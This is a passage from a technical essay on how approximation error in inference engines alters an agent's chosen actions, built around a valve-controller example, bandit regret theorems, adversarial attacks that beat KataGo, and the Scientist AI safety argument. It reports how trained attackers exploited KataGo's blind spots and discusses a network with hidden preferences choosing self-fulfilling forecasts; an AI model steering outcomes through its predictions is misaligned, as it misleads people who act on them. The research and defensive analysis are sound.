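| Full active inference | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

In RockSample, a robot can check whether rocks are good or bad, collect them, or leave for a fixed reward of 1. Only the agent with the full correction checked any rocks, and it collected 98.7% of the good ones. All the other agents went straight to the exit.

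The planning correction made little difference here, although in the coin example planning inference was the only query that selected the informative action. The results probably differ because the planned actions in the coin example can depend on the coin. Nuijten and colleagues instead hold the agent's beliefs about the rocks fixed while it plans, so a plan can't include "collect this rock if the check shows it is good". A planner that allowed such plans would value the check solely because it raises expected reward. The information bonus makes up for this restriction, so these results don't show that agents need a separate drive to seek information.

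The comparison is also less controlled than Kouw's. The iterative algorithms are not guaranteed to converge, and the researchers tuned one setting separately for each method and environment. Some of the gaps could therefore come from approximate computation, although it is hard to see how that would explain the RockSample result.

### Is the query part of the model or the engine?

In these examples, the dynamics and rewards determine an action only once someone states the query. An auditor who read only those parts of the coin model couldn't tell whether the agent would choose A or B. This looks like a serious problem for the model view, because the query is often written in the planner's code.

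Defenders of the model view can reply that the query belongs in the audited specification. They already include the utilities and the action rule there, and a query is an action rule for several moves. The query also has an exact mathematical answer that doesn't depend on any software. An auditor given the instruction "maximize the probability of success over policies that can react to the coin" can work out by hand that the agent should choose B.

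This reply works because the disagreements among exact queries involve no engine error. But it requires a longer specification than most designers would think to write, because saying that the agent uses planning as inference leaves several choices open. The specification has to state what the agent's plans can react to, whether averaging comes before or after the exponential, the value of $\lambda$, the weight given to information, and whether the agent draws its action at random or takes the best one.

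A designer can make the query visible by writing it into the model. De Vries and colleagues do this for active inference by adding priors, so that ordinary inference on the enlarged model also favors plans that gain information. But these priors depend on the result of the inference. For instance, the added prior on a plan depends on how uncertain the engine's inference leaves the outcome of that plan. An auditor can read the formula for this prior, but has to solve the inference problem to find out how strongly it favors a given plan.

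The boundary is even less clear in VBP. The algorithm breaks down if it uses the planning entropy alone, so Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues mix in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the marginal entropy, which helps it converge. They typically start with $\epsilon$ at 1 and lower it with each iteration, to 0.1 after ten iterations and 0.01 after a hundred. They prove that the mixture is equivalent to giving the agent a bonus for unpredictable actions, and that the size of the bonus depends on $\epsilon$. Engineers who stop the algorithm after ten iterations to save time therefore also change what the agent is trying to maximize. An audit of the model alone would leave $\epsilon$ to the engineers because it looks like an engine setting.

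## How does approximation error change the actions an agent chooses?

Suppose the designers have fixed the query, so only the engine's error can make the agent choose a bad action. The harm from that error depends on how far the engine's answer is from the exact one and on how much is at stake.

### A bound on the loss

Let $p$ be the exact posterior, $q$ the engine's approximation, $d$ the total variation distance between them, and $R$ the difference between the best and worst possible utilities. Replacing $p$ with $q$ moves at most $d$ of the probability between outcomes, so it changes any action's expected utility by at most $Rd$.

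Write $U_p(a)$ for the expected utility of action $a$ under $p$, and $U_q(a)$ for the same thing under $q$. The exact agent takes the action $a^*$ that is best under $p$, and the approximate agent takes the action $a_q$ that is best under $q$. The approximate agent's loss splits into three parts:

$$U_p(a^*) - U_p(a_q) = \big[U_p(a^*) - U_q(a^*)\big] + \big[U_q(a^*) - U_q(a_q)\big] + \big[U_q(a_q) - U_p(a_q)\big].$$

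The first and last brackets are each at most $Rd$. The middle one can't be positive, because $a_q$ is the best action under $q$. So the loss is at most $2Rd$.

This bound is reassuring when utilities span a small range. If every outcome is worth between −1 and +1, an error of 0.01 lowers the agent's expected utility by at most 0.04. But the valve controller's utilities run from −5,000 to +1, so the same error gives a bound of about 100, equal to the utility of a hundred successful runs. To bring the bound below 1, the engine would need an error below 0.0001.

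An engine that gives a fault probability of zero after silence has an error of 0.00106. The bound is then 10.6, about 2.5 times the real loss of 4.31, so it is not especially loose here.

Because the controller has only two actions, we can also calculate exactly how much error is needed to change its decision. It runs the valve when the reported fault probability is below 1 in 5,001, or about 0.0002.

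| Reading | Exact posterior of a fault | How far the engine can understate it before the controller runs the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Silence | 0.00106 | 0.00086 |

When stopped after one step, the Metropolis–Hastings engine returned 0.182 for an alarm, an error of 0.028. That error is more than 30 times the margin after silence, but it does no harm after an alarm. An auditor therefore can't say that an engine is accurate enough without knowing the reading and the utilities.

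### Too few samples

Suppose an engine with no defects draws independent samples from the exact posterior and reports the fraction that are faults. After silence, a batch of $n$ samples contains no faults with probability $(1-0.00106)^n$.

| Samples per decision | How often the controller runs the valve after silence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 35% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% |
| 5,500 | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

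The exact agent would never run the valve on these readings, but the controller may, and taking slightly more samples can make this error more likely. Going from 5,000 samples to 5,500 makes it four times as likely. With 5,000 samples, a single fault gives an estimate of 1 in 5,000, just high enough for the controller to hold. With 5,500, a single fault gives 1 in 5,500, which is too low, so the controller holds only if the samples include at least two faults.

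These mistakes could easily escape notice. Over 1,000 silent readings, the controller with 100 samples runs the valve about 900 times, and on average the valve is faulty in about one of those runs. In nearly four out of ten such periods, it is faulty in none of them, and the record shows a profit of about 900 units where an exact agent would have earned nothing.

A larger error can lead to a safer action. If a batch of 100 samples contains one fault, the estimate is 0.01. That is eight times as far from the exact answer as an estimate of zero, but it leads the controller to hold.

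### Why the usual variational objective misses the fault

Most variational engines minimize $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, and this measure also ranks the valve engine's possible answers badly.

| Reported probability of a fault after silence | Total variation error | $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$ | Controller's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | Infinite | Run |
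| 0.000001 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0063 | Run |
| 0.01 | 0.0089 | 0.0135 | 0.0066 | Hold |

$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is an average over the states to which $q$ gives nonzero probability. If $q$ gives the fault zero probability, the fault contributes nothing to that average. The only penalty is for making "no fault" slightly too probable, which is $-\log 0.99894 \approx 0.001$. The utilities don't appear in the formula, so the penalty would be the same whether a fault caused a loss of 5 or 5 million.

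A variational engine that could choose any fault probability would still find the exact one, since only the exact answer has a divergence of zero. But if its family of distributions cannot represent both the common case and the rare one, the engine will drop the rare case, because that adds the least divergence.

The divergence in the other order, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, rules out the answer of zero. But it gives only a small penalty to an answer of one in a million, which is equally dangerous, and ranks that answer ahead of the safe one.

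Engineers would regard a divergence of 0.001 as excellent. According to *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019), a variational engine's answer can easily have a divergence between 1 and almost 500. *Practical bounds on the error of Bayesian posterior approximations* (2018) shows that a small divergence can guarantee good estimates of means and quantiles, but the estimated variance may still be arbitrarily bad.

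Plummer (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*, proposes measuring how much divergence is acceptable for a particular decision. He calls an approximation adequate if the action it leads to is nearly optimal under the exact posterior. He defines the "failure radius" as the smallest KL divergence from a starting distribution to any distribution that leads to an unacceptable action. Measured from the valve's exact posterior, the failure radius is about 0.165 after an alarm but only 0.0005 after silence. Any approximation with a smaller $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ than the radius for that observation leads to the right action.

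By this standard, a posterior can be badly wrong and still be adequate. Plummer notes that an agent penalized by the square of its estimation error needs only the correct posterior mean. The mean-field engine got the means right for two correlated variables, so its error would not change such an agent's choices, but it would badly mislead an agent with a safety limit.

### Small errors over many decisions

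Researchers have studied whether an agent that learns from experience corrects its engine's mistakes over time. They use *bandit problems*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and has to learn their average rewards. They measure performance by *regret*, which is how much less reward the agent collects than it would have by always choosing the best arm. If regret grows linearly, the agent keeps losing reward at a steady average rate.

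*Thompson sampling* is a popular method for these problems. In each round, the agent draws one set of average rewards from its posterior and chooses the arm with the highest average reward in that draw. It therefore explores less as it becomes more certain. With exact inference, its average loss per round approaches zero under standard conditions.

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) proved in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* that a small constant inference error can remove this guarantee in two ways, depending on how we measure the error.

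First, suppose the engine keeps $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ small. It could still divide the exact probability that the better arm is better by 1.01 and give the rest of the probability to the worse arm. The divergence would never exceed $\log 1.01$, or about 0.01, but the agent would pick the worse arm in at least about 1% of rounds, however much data it collected.

Keeping $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ small allows a different failure. Suppose arm 1 is better, but the prior gives a 99% probability that arm 2 is. An engine that drops the remaining 1% has a divergence of $-\log 0.99$, again about 0.01, and makes the agent always choose arm 2. If the rewards from arm 2 reveal nothing about which arm is better, the exact posterior stays at 99%, so the divergence stays at about 0.01. The valve engine made the same mistake, but here the mistake also prevents the agent from collecting the evidence that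 would expose it.

Phan and colleagues also found a remedy for the second failure. In each round, the agent chooses an arm at random with a small probability. This probability shrinks over time, but slowly enough that the agent never stops trying every arm, and $1/t$ in round $t$ is slow enough. The exact posterior then concentrates nearly all its probability on the best arm, and an approximation with a bounded $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ can't put much probability where the posterior has almost none. Under the theorem's conditions, average regret falls to zero even if the inference error is a large constant.

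Forced exploration doesn't fix the first failure. That agent already tries both arms and learns correctly, but its engine keeps adding probability to the wrong arm.

Simulations showed the same pattern. With two arms, random choices helped an engine whose posterior was too narrow, but not one whose posterior was too wide. They also reduced the regret of a mean-field engine in a problem with 50 arms and 3,000 rounds.

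For a safety-critical agent, this remedy may be worse than the problem. At a rate of $1/t$, the valve controller would make about 14 random choices in a million rounds, and the first ones would come when it had the least data. An exact Thompson sampler doesn't need this extra randomness, so an auditor who read only the model would have no reason to expect it.

The theorems describe worst cases. Phan and colleagues emphasize that low regret is still possible with approximate inference, but that a small divergence alone does not guarantee it.

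### How fast must the error shrink?

*On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* by Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020) gives a simple example of how regret depends on the rate at which the error falls. Arm 1 has an average reward of 1 and arm 2 an average of 0. After $n$ observations of arm 2, the engine draws that arm's average reward from the exact posterior, except that with probability $n^{-\alpha}$ it draws 2, which usually makes arm 2 look better than arm 1. Regret over $T$ rounds then grows at least as fast as $T^{1-\alpha}$.

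Ignoring constant factors, we can compare three engines over a million rounds:

| Total variation error after $n$ observations | Order of the regret after a million rounds |
|---|---|
| Constant at 0.01 | 10,000 |
| $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 2,000 |
| $1/n$ | 14 |

The last row matches the logarithmic growth that exact Thompson sampling achieves. So an engine that was accurate enough at the start of a deployment may not be accurate enough later, even if it hasn't changed.

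Mazumdar and colleagues also built engines that improve quickly enough. They use Langevin sampling, a form of MCMC that follows the slope of the posterior and adds random noise. Each round starts from the previous round's sample, so the engines need only a fixed number of steps per round. The proof requires posteriors with a single peak, which excludes cases like the valve and pump, where an earlier sampler got stuck.

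The algorithm also samples from a widened version of the model's posterior, because the proof requires enough variation to keep the agent from giving up on the best arm too early. An engine that returned the model's exact posterior would therefore not be running the algorithm that the guarantee covers.

Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems*, instead limited the KL divergence in both orders. Their agent chooses the arm whose reward is highest at an optimistic quantile of the approximate posterior, rather than sampling. With yes-or-no rewards, its regret grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt{T}$ for any fixed limit on the two divergences. As data accumulates, the exact posteriors of a good arm and a bad one move so far apart that no approximation within the limit can swap them. If the engine limits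 only $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, regret can again grow linearly, both for this agent and for Thompson sampling.

Huang and colleagues also had to change the action rule. The standard rule uses a quantile that approaches 1 at a rate of $1/t$, but they slowed the rate to about $1/\sqrt{t}$ because inference errors shift extreme quantiles too much. A designer with an exact inference engine would prefer the standard rule.

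None of this protects the valve controller from a single bad decision. If an engine gives a fault probability of one in a million after silence, its divergence is small in both orders, yet the controller runs the valve. Regret bounds allow for mistakes while an agent learns, which is acceptable only if the agent can recover from them.

### Errors that carry forward

In a POMDP, the agent can't observe the state directly, so it updates a posterior, usually called its *belief*, after every reading. Each update starts from the previous belief, so errors can carry forward. *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches* (2025) bounds the factor by which a single exact update can enlarge an existing error, measured in total variation. This bound is the highest probability that any hidden state gives the reading, divided by the reading's overall probability.

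For the valve, this factor is 1.01 after silence and 15.4 after an alarm. If the controller starts from a fault probability of 0.011 instead of 0.010, an alarm raises its estimate to 0.167 instead of 0.154, a 13-fold increase in the error. Errors can therefore grow most after surprising readings, when an agent may most need an accurate belief.

*Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs* (Poupart and Boutilier, 2000) showed early on that the size of a belief error is a poor guide to the loss it causes. In its example, a machine stamps four parts and may itself be faulty, with a probability of, say, 0.5. If it is faulty, parts 1 and 2 each come out faulty with probability 0.8 instead of 0.1, and parts 3 and 4 each with probability 0.1 instead of 0.05. The agent can process or reject parts 1 and 2 individually, but it has to process parts 3 and 4 together or reject both. Processing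 parts 3 and 4 when both are faulty results in a loss of 2,000.

All four parts are correlated because the machine may have a fault. To save computation, the agent keeps one correlation and treats the other parts as independent.

| | Parts 1 and 2 | Parts 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability that both are faulty | 0.325 | 0.00625 |
| Probability if treated as independent | 0.2025 | 0.005625 |
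| Loss from ignoring the correlation | 0 | 1.0 |

Ignoring the correlation between parts 1 and 2 causes a large error in the probability that both are faulty, but the agent never uses that probability because it decides about each part separately. Ignoring the correlation between parts 3 and 4 changes a probability by less than 0.001, but it raises the apparent value of processing them from 2.3 to 3.55. Rejecting them is worth 3.3, so the agent processes them when it should reject them.

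Poupart and Boutilier tried three standard measures of distance, including KL divergence, and all three favored keeping the correlation between parts 1 and 2. Over 1,000 random values for the machine's fault probability, keeping that correlation led to a wrong action 520 times, with an average loss of 0.69.

Their alternative starts from the solved decision problem. For each plan that could be optimal, the method finds every other plan that the approximation might make the agent switch to, and calculates the largest possible loss from such a switch. If no switch can cause a loss greater than $B$ and the agent discounts each future step by a factor $\gamma$, the total loss is at most $B/(1-\gamma)$. In the factory, a search guided by these losses kept the correlation between parts 3 and 4 and lost nothing. But the method requires solving the decision problem first, which is impossible for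 many realistic agents.

### Planners with a finite number of particles

Many current planners represent the belief as a collection of *particles*, each one a possible state of the world. *POrTAL* (2025) describes how POMCP, a widely used planner, takes the probability of a state to be the fraction of particles in that state. This method avoids compute-intensive exact updates and needs only a simulator of the environment.

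A particle filter usually updates the belief by giving each particle a weight for how well it explains the new reading, then drawing a new set of particles according to those weights. *Conditional Deep Generative Models for Belief State Planning* (2025) warns of *particle depletion*, where a few particles end up with most of the weight. Rare states may then disappear from the set.

For the valve, depletion can be worse than a single bad sample. Suppose the controller uses 1,000 particles and the first reading is silence. More than a third of the time, no particle with a fault survives. If the alarm then sounds, the exact probability of a fault is about 0.019, and running the valve has an expected utility of −93. But the filter can only reweight the particles it has, and none of them contains a fault, so it still gives a fault probability of zero and the controller runs the valve.

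One remedy is to add new particles that match the recent actions and readings. This works only if the engineers have an efficient way to generate them.

Tan and Xu (2026), in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, analyze a complete agent that learns its model, tracks its belief with particles and plans by tree search. They prove that its total regret is at most the sum of four kinds of error:

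| Source of error | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| The learned model differs from the world | More data |
| The particles differ from the exact belief | More particles |
| The planner simulates too few futures | More simulations |
| At the end of its search, the planner assumes that it will know the state | Deeper search |

Only the first of these errors comes from the model. The other three come from the engine, and an auditor can't estimate them without knowing its settings. With a fixed number of simulations, searching deeper reduces the fourth error but increases the third, so beyond a certain depth the bound gets worse.

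The proof relies on what Tan and Xu call stringent conditions on how the hidden state changes and how readings depend on it. In a test problem that met these conditions, each error fell at the predicted rate. For other problems, the list is still useful for identifying where losses come from, but the numerical guarantee may not hold.

An agent's average cost can look acceptable even when its belief assigns some probability to dangerous states. In *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, Pariente and Indelman (2026) therefore replace the average with the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost over only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the belief. Existing planners can use CVaR without other changes.

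If $\alpha$ is 0.01, the valve controller considers only the worst 1% of its belief, so it runs the valve only if the reported fault probability is below about 1 in 500,000, instead of 1 in 5,001. With 10,000 independent samples, a single fault is enough to make it hold, and the chance of running the valve after silence falls from about 1 in 3,500 to about 1 in 41,000. But the designers have changed the action rule, and an exact agent with the new rule would also hold after two silent readings, even though running then has a positive expected value.

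CVaR doesn't help if none of the engine's particles contain the fault, because the worst 1% of the particles then looks as safe as the rest. The guarantee from Pariente and Indelman therefore requires the distribution that generates the particles to cover every state that the exact belief includes. The guarantee also multiplies the engine's error by $R/\alpha$. For an engine that misses the fault after silence, this allows an error of 531 in the estimated cost of running the valve, which equals the actual error.

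### Fitting the approximation to the decision

If some errors matter much more than others, an engine could concentrate on avoiding the most serious ones. This is the idea behind *loss-calibrated inference*, which Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011) introduced in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, using the example of a nuclear power plant.

The operator can shut the plant down at a moderate cost or keep it running and risk a meltdown if the temperature is above a critical level. The posterior for the temperature has a large peak at safe values and a small one near the critical level, but the engine has to approximate it with a single normal distribution. Minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ gives a distribution that covers the large peak and ignores the small one. Minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ gives a wider distribution with the correct mean and variance,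 but it still understates the danger. Both approximations lead the operator to keep the plant running when the exact posterior would have led to a shutdown.

A distribution with the right mean and variance can fail badly. Suppose 99% of the probability follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the other 1% lies close to 6, and the critical level is 5.

| Distribution of temperature | Probability of exceeding 5 |
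|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1 in 100 |
| Normal with the same mean and variance | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Normal fitted to the large peak | About 1 in 3.5 million |

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues propose choosing the approximation that leads to the smallest loss under the exact posterior, the same loss that $2Rd$ bounds. In the power plant, a normal distribution that gives enough probability to high temperatures leads to the right decision, although it describes the posterior poorly. Many different distributions do equally well, because the operator has only two options.

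Calculating this loss exactly requires the exact posterior, so the paper introduces an approximate algorithm called loss-EM. It alternates between fitting $q$ to the posterior multiplied by the utility of the current action and picking the best action given $q$. In the paper's experiments on a classification task, loss-EM worked better than ordinary approximate inference, especially when one type of mistake carried a larger loss than the other.

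Loss-EM requires positive utilities, so the designer first adds a constant to all of them. This never changes an exact agent's choice, but it can change loss-EM's. Suppose we add 5,001 to the valve's utilities and start the algorithm from "run" after a silent reading. Running a faulty valve now has a utility of 1 and running a sound one 5,002, so multiplying by utility almost eliminates the fault from $q$. "Run" then still looks best, so the algorithm stays there. If we add a million instead, the fault keeps nearly all its weight, and the algorithm switches to "hold". Lacoste-Julien and colleagues show that their method approaches ordinary variational inference as the constant grows, so designers can't just make it as large as possible.

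A later test also gave mixed results. In *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*, Morais and Pillow (2022) reran a version of the reactor problem with four inference engines. The agent left the reactor on with two ordinary engines and with a loss-calibrated variational one. It shut the reactor down only with their own method, which treats the utility as an additional factor in the posterior. They describe the gains from calibration on classification tasks as modest.

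### When the engine's answer depends on the utilities

With exact inference, the posterior doesn't depend on the utilities, so an auditor can check the probabilities before the utilities, and engineers can build the inference engine without knowing what the agent will use it for. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues argue that approximate inference breaks this separation, because the best approximation for one set of utilities may be a poor one for another.

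The valve example shows this even with an ordinary engine. If the penalty for running a faulty valve were 500 instead of 5,000, running the valve after silence would have an expected utility of +0.47. The exact agent would then run the valve, and so would an agent whose engine gave a fault probability of zero, so the same engine error would be harmless.

Supporters of the model view can answer that engineers need an audit of the model, utilities and action rule to learn how accurate the engine must be. For the valve, the auditor could require the engine to return a fault probability above 0.0002 after silence, and leave the engineers to meet that requirement. This division of labor is useful when the auditor can calculate the exact posterior, but in larger models the margin for error is usually as hard to calculate as the posterior.

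Loss-calibrated engines are harder to fit into this arrangement because they aren't designed to return the model's posterior. In the power plant example, the approximation that led to the right decision could fail an accuracy test, while the one with the correct mean and variance might pass. If an engineer changed a penalty, the engine would also output different probabilities, even with the same world model and readings.

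*Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that partly avoids this problem. It corrects the predictions after inference to favor high-utility decisions, without changing the inference algorithm, so engineers can still test the engine against the declared posterior. But the correction is a new component between the engine and the action rule, and it can change the agent's actions even if the model, the utilities and the engine stay the same.

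## What changes when the inference engine is a trained neural network?

An amortized engine is a neural network that engineers train in advance on cases simulated from the model. Its mistakes therefore depend on its training as well as on the model and the reading.

### Learning from simulated cases

Each simulated case consists of hidden facts $x$ and a reading $y$. Engineers train a network $q$ to give the hidden facts a high probability when it sees only the reading. On average over the simulated cases, training reduces

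$$-\mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}[\log q(x\mid y)] = \mathbb{E}_{p(y)}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x\mid y)\,\|\,q(x\mid y)\big)\big] + \text{a constant}.$$

The exact posterior would minimize this average, but the average weights each reading by how often the model produces it. A divergence of 10 on a reading that occurs once in a million runs adds only 0.00001 to the average.

The simplest trained engine for the valve would store two numbers, the fraction of faults among the simulated alarms and the fraction among the simulated silences. A silent fault has a probability of 0.001, so 1,000 simulated cases contain one on average. About 37% of the time they contain none, and the engine assigns zero probability to a fault after silence. The earlier engine, which drew 1,000 fresh samples for each decision, made this mistake on 35% of silent readings. The trained engine uses the same stored numbers for every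 decision, so until someone retrains it, it makes the mistake on every silent reading or on none.

An auditor could find this error by trying both readings. But 30 yes-or-no sensors would have more than a billion combinations of readings. The network would have to generalize to most of them from the cases it saw in training, and the auditor could test only a few.

*Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (2025) includes this limitation in its definition of amortized inference. An engine counts as amortized only relative to a particular distribution of data and contexts, for which it must give approximate posteriors without further training. A claim that such an engine is accurate is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the distribution. A damaged sensor, for example, may produce a reading that the model almost never generates. An MCMC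 engine would still sample toward the model's posterior for that reading, but the network's training may have done nothing to bring its answer closer to that posterior.

### Small changes in the readings

A trained network can go wrong even on familiar readings if someone deliberately alters them. Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, searched for small changes to the observations that would most distort the network's posterior. On several benchmark problems and one from neuroscience, barely noticeable changes drastically altered the posterior, and data simulated from the altered posteriors looked highly unrealistic.

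The model itself usually doesn't cause such jumps. According to *Variational objectives for amortized Bayesian inference in inverse problems* (2026), the exact posterior changes continuously with the data under suitable regularity conditions. But a continuous change can be very steep, so an auditor still has to compare the network's output with the exact posterior.

Suppose a hidden pressure has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a sensor adds normal noise with variance 1. The exact posterior mean is half the reading, and the posterior variance is 0.5. Now suppose the network has learned the correct variance, but near one reading its mean rises by 50 for each unit of input instead of by 0.5. For a small change $\delta$ in the reading, the network's output changes by a divergence of about

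$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(y)\,\delta^2,$$

where $I(y)$, the Fisher information, measures how sharply the output distribution responds to the reading. Here it equals the squared slope divided by the variance.

| | Fisher information | Shift in the mean if the reading rises by 0.01 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.000025 |
| Network near the bad reading | 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

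Gloeckler and colleagues made their networks more robust by penalizing Fisher information during training. The penalty can't be too large, though, because the output of a network with zero Fisher information would not depend on its sensor readings.

Some fragility comes from the model itself. In the pressure example, a broken sensor that reads 100 moves the exact posterior mean to 50. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) found that, for estimating the mean of a normal distribution, a trained engine was about as sensitive to outliers as the exact posterior. The paper's remedy, adding contaminated data to the simulated training cases, made the engines more robust, but they extracted less information from clean data.

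This remedy poses a problem for anyone who audits only the model, because the written model still describes sensors that never fail. The retrained network approximates the posterior of a different model, in which sensors sometimes fail, and that assumption appears only in the training data.

Another defense uses the written model to check the network. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) relies on a consequence of Bayes' rule, that the prior times the likelihood, divided by the posterior, is the same for every hidden state. After an alarm, the valve's exact posterior gives 0.009/0.154 for "fault" and 0.0495/0.846 for "no fault", both about 0.0585. If a network reported a fault probability of 0.05, the two ratios would be 0.18 and 0.052. This mismatch shows the error even if nobody knows whether the valve was faulty, so engineers can train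 the network on real readings as well as simulated ones. But if they choose which states to compare by sampling from the network's posterior, and the network gives a fault zero probability, the fault state will never be sampled and the check will miss the error.

### Go has perfect rules and imperfect players

The board game Go is close to a natural experiment for comparing the two views of auditing, because nobody disputes its world model. The 2025 proposal for a Scientist AI uses Go as an example of a simple model that is hard to reason with, because the rules fit on about a page of code but strong play requires a large neural network. Two players take turns placing stones, and a group of stones is captured when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. The rules determine who would win from any position with perfect play, but there are roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions, too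 many to compute the answer by brute force.

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, approximates perfect play. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses those estimates to look ahead. With enough search, KataGo is far stronger than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs purely to beat KataGo. These attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The first attacker got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, while the attacker was ahead on points. Under the rules KataGo was using, two passes in a row end the game, so the attacker could then pass and win. It won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo.

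The researchers then blocked premature passes and trained a second attacker, which found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it, because KataGo did not detect the danger in time. The attacker used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute, and it loses to amateurs. Its strategy also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn to win with it.

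KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

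| Program attacked | Positions searched per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer-based program | 65,536 | 78% |

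All but one of these attacks exploited rings. The exception, in the third row, persuaded KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit.

Each defense made the known attacks much less effective. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources, so a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program secure. The amount of search also mattered a great deal. With the same rules and network, another attacker beat the nine-round program in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show whether later versions of KataGo have the same weakness.

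An auditor who read the rules could have learned that rings are legal, that players capture them like any other group, and that passing early can lose a won game. The auditor could also use the rules to replay a lost game and check that KataGo blundered. But nothing in the rules shows that rings are difficult, and people don't find them difficult. An amateur playing by the same rules as KataGo reliably beats the attacker, while KataGo does not, so the weakness is in the engine.

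The two-stone giveaway is even harder to predict from the rules. KataGo gave up the stones when a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from recapturing. It had trained under that rule, and one of the network's inputs marked the moves the rule forbids. An auditor who confirmed that the program had the correct rule would have had no reason to expect this mistake.

Examining the rules and the engine together through ordinary games would not have been enough either. KataGo's record against strong opponents was excellent, and researchers found the flaw only when they trained programs to look for ways to beat it. A valve controller has no opponent trying to confuse it, so it might never encounter the equivalent of a ring. That would make the weakness less urgent, but an auditor could not rule it out by examining the model alone.

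### Could the engine acquire aims of its own?

KataGo's blunders serve no purpose, but AI safety researchers also worry that a much more capable network could make errors that do. The inference machine in the Scientist AI proposal would answer questions about almost anything, and people would act on its answers. If training rewarded the accuracy of its predictions after deployment, the network could improve its score by making the world more predictable. Some predictions also make themselves true. Depositors who hear that a bank will fail may withdraw their money and cause the failure, while a reassuring forecast might have been just as accurate. A network with hidden preferences could choose the forecast that leads to the outcome it prefers and still be accurate.

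The 2025 proposal is designed to leave no room for such choices. Its training objective has a single best solution, so each question has only one correct probability, unless the question assumes something with probability zero. Any answer to such a question satisfies the objective, so the proposed system would reject contradictory questions. The network would also train on a fixed dataset, with no feedback from the outside world, and start afresh for each question so that it could not carry plans from one to the next.

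The proposal also argues that hidden goals would make a theory longer, and that each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability, so ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less probable. This argument works for the theories in the world model but not for the network that reasons with them, because the network is not a theory with a prior. For the network, the proposal relies on a weaker argument, that limited computing power leaves little capacity for anything except accurate answers.

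A unique correct answer also helps less when training stops early. The proposal acknowledges that a finite network may overlook good theories or get their details wrong. It would supply the system with existing human theories so that it at least considers those. It would also put confidence intervals around the network's probabilities, so that a safety check can be stricter when the intervals are wide. Neither measure guarantees that the system will discover a theory nobody has thought of.

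An engine with a low training loss can also give a dangerous answer. In the valve example, the divergence that training reduces is nearly the same whether the engine reports a fault probability of one in a million or one in a hundred after silence. But the controller runs the valve in the first case and holds in the second.

### The 2026 safety argument

LawZero, the nonprofit developing the Scientist AI, published a formal argument about these imperfect networks in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers a network, the Predictor, that estimates the probability of any statement given any other. Its target is the posterior defined by a broad prior over causal models and a fixed dataset. The dataset separates records such as "someone claimed X" from established facts, so that the Predictor learns to explain what people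 write instead of imitating it.

The theorem is about which networks training is likely to produce, so the argument has a different subject from an audit of a readable model. The causal models define the target, but nobody can compute it. A companion network proposes explanations in plain language, but the Predictor assigns their probabilities.

The designers first specify a harmful event. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, with a filter that withholds answers it judges too risky, raises the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount compared with never answering at all. The theorem then groups all possible Predictors into narrow bands with nearly equal training loss, like the two valve engines. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within a band. Then,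 at every step of training,

$$P(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C\,R.$$

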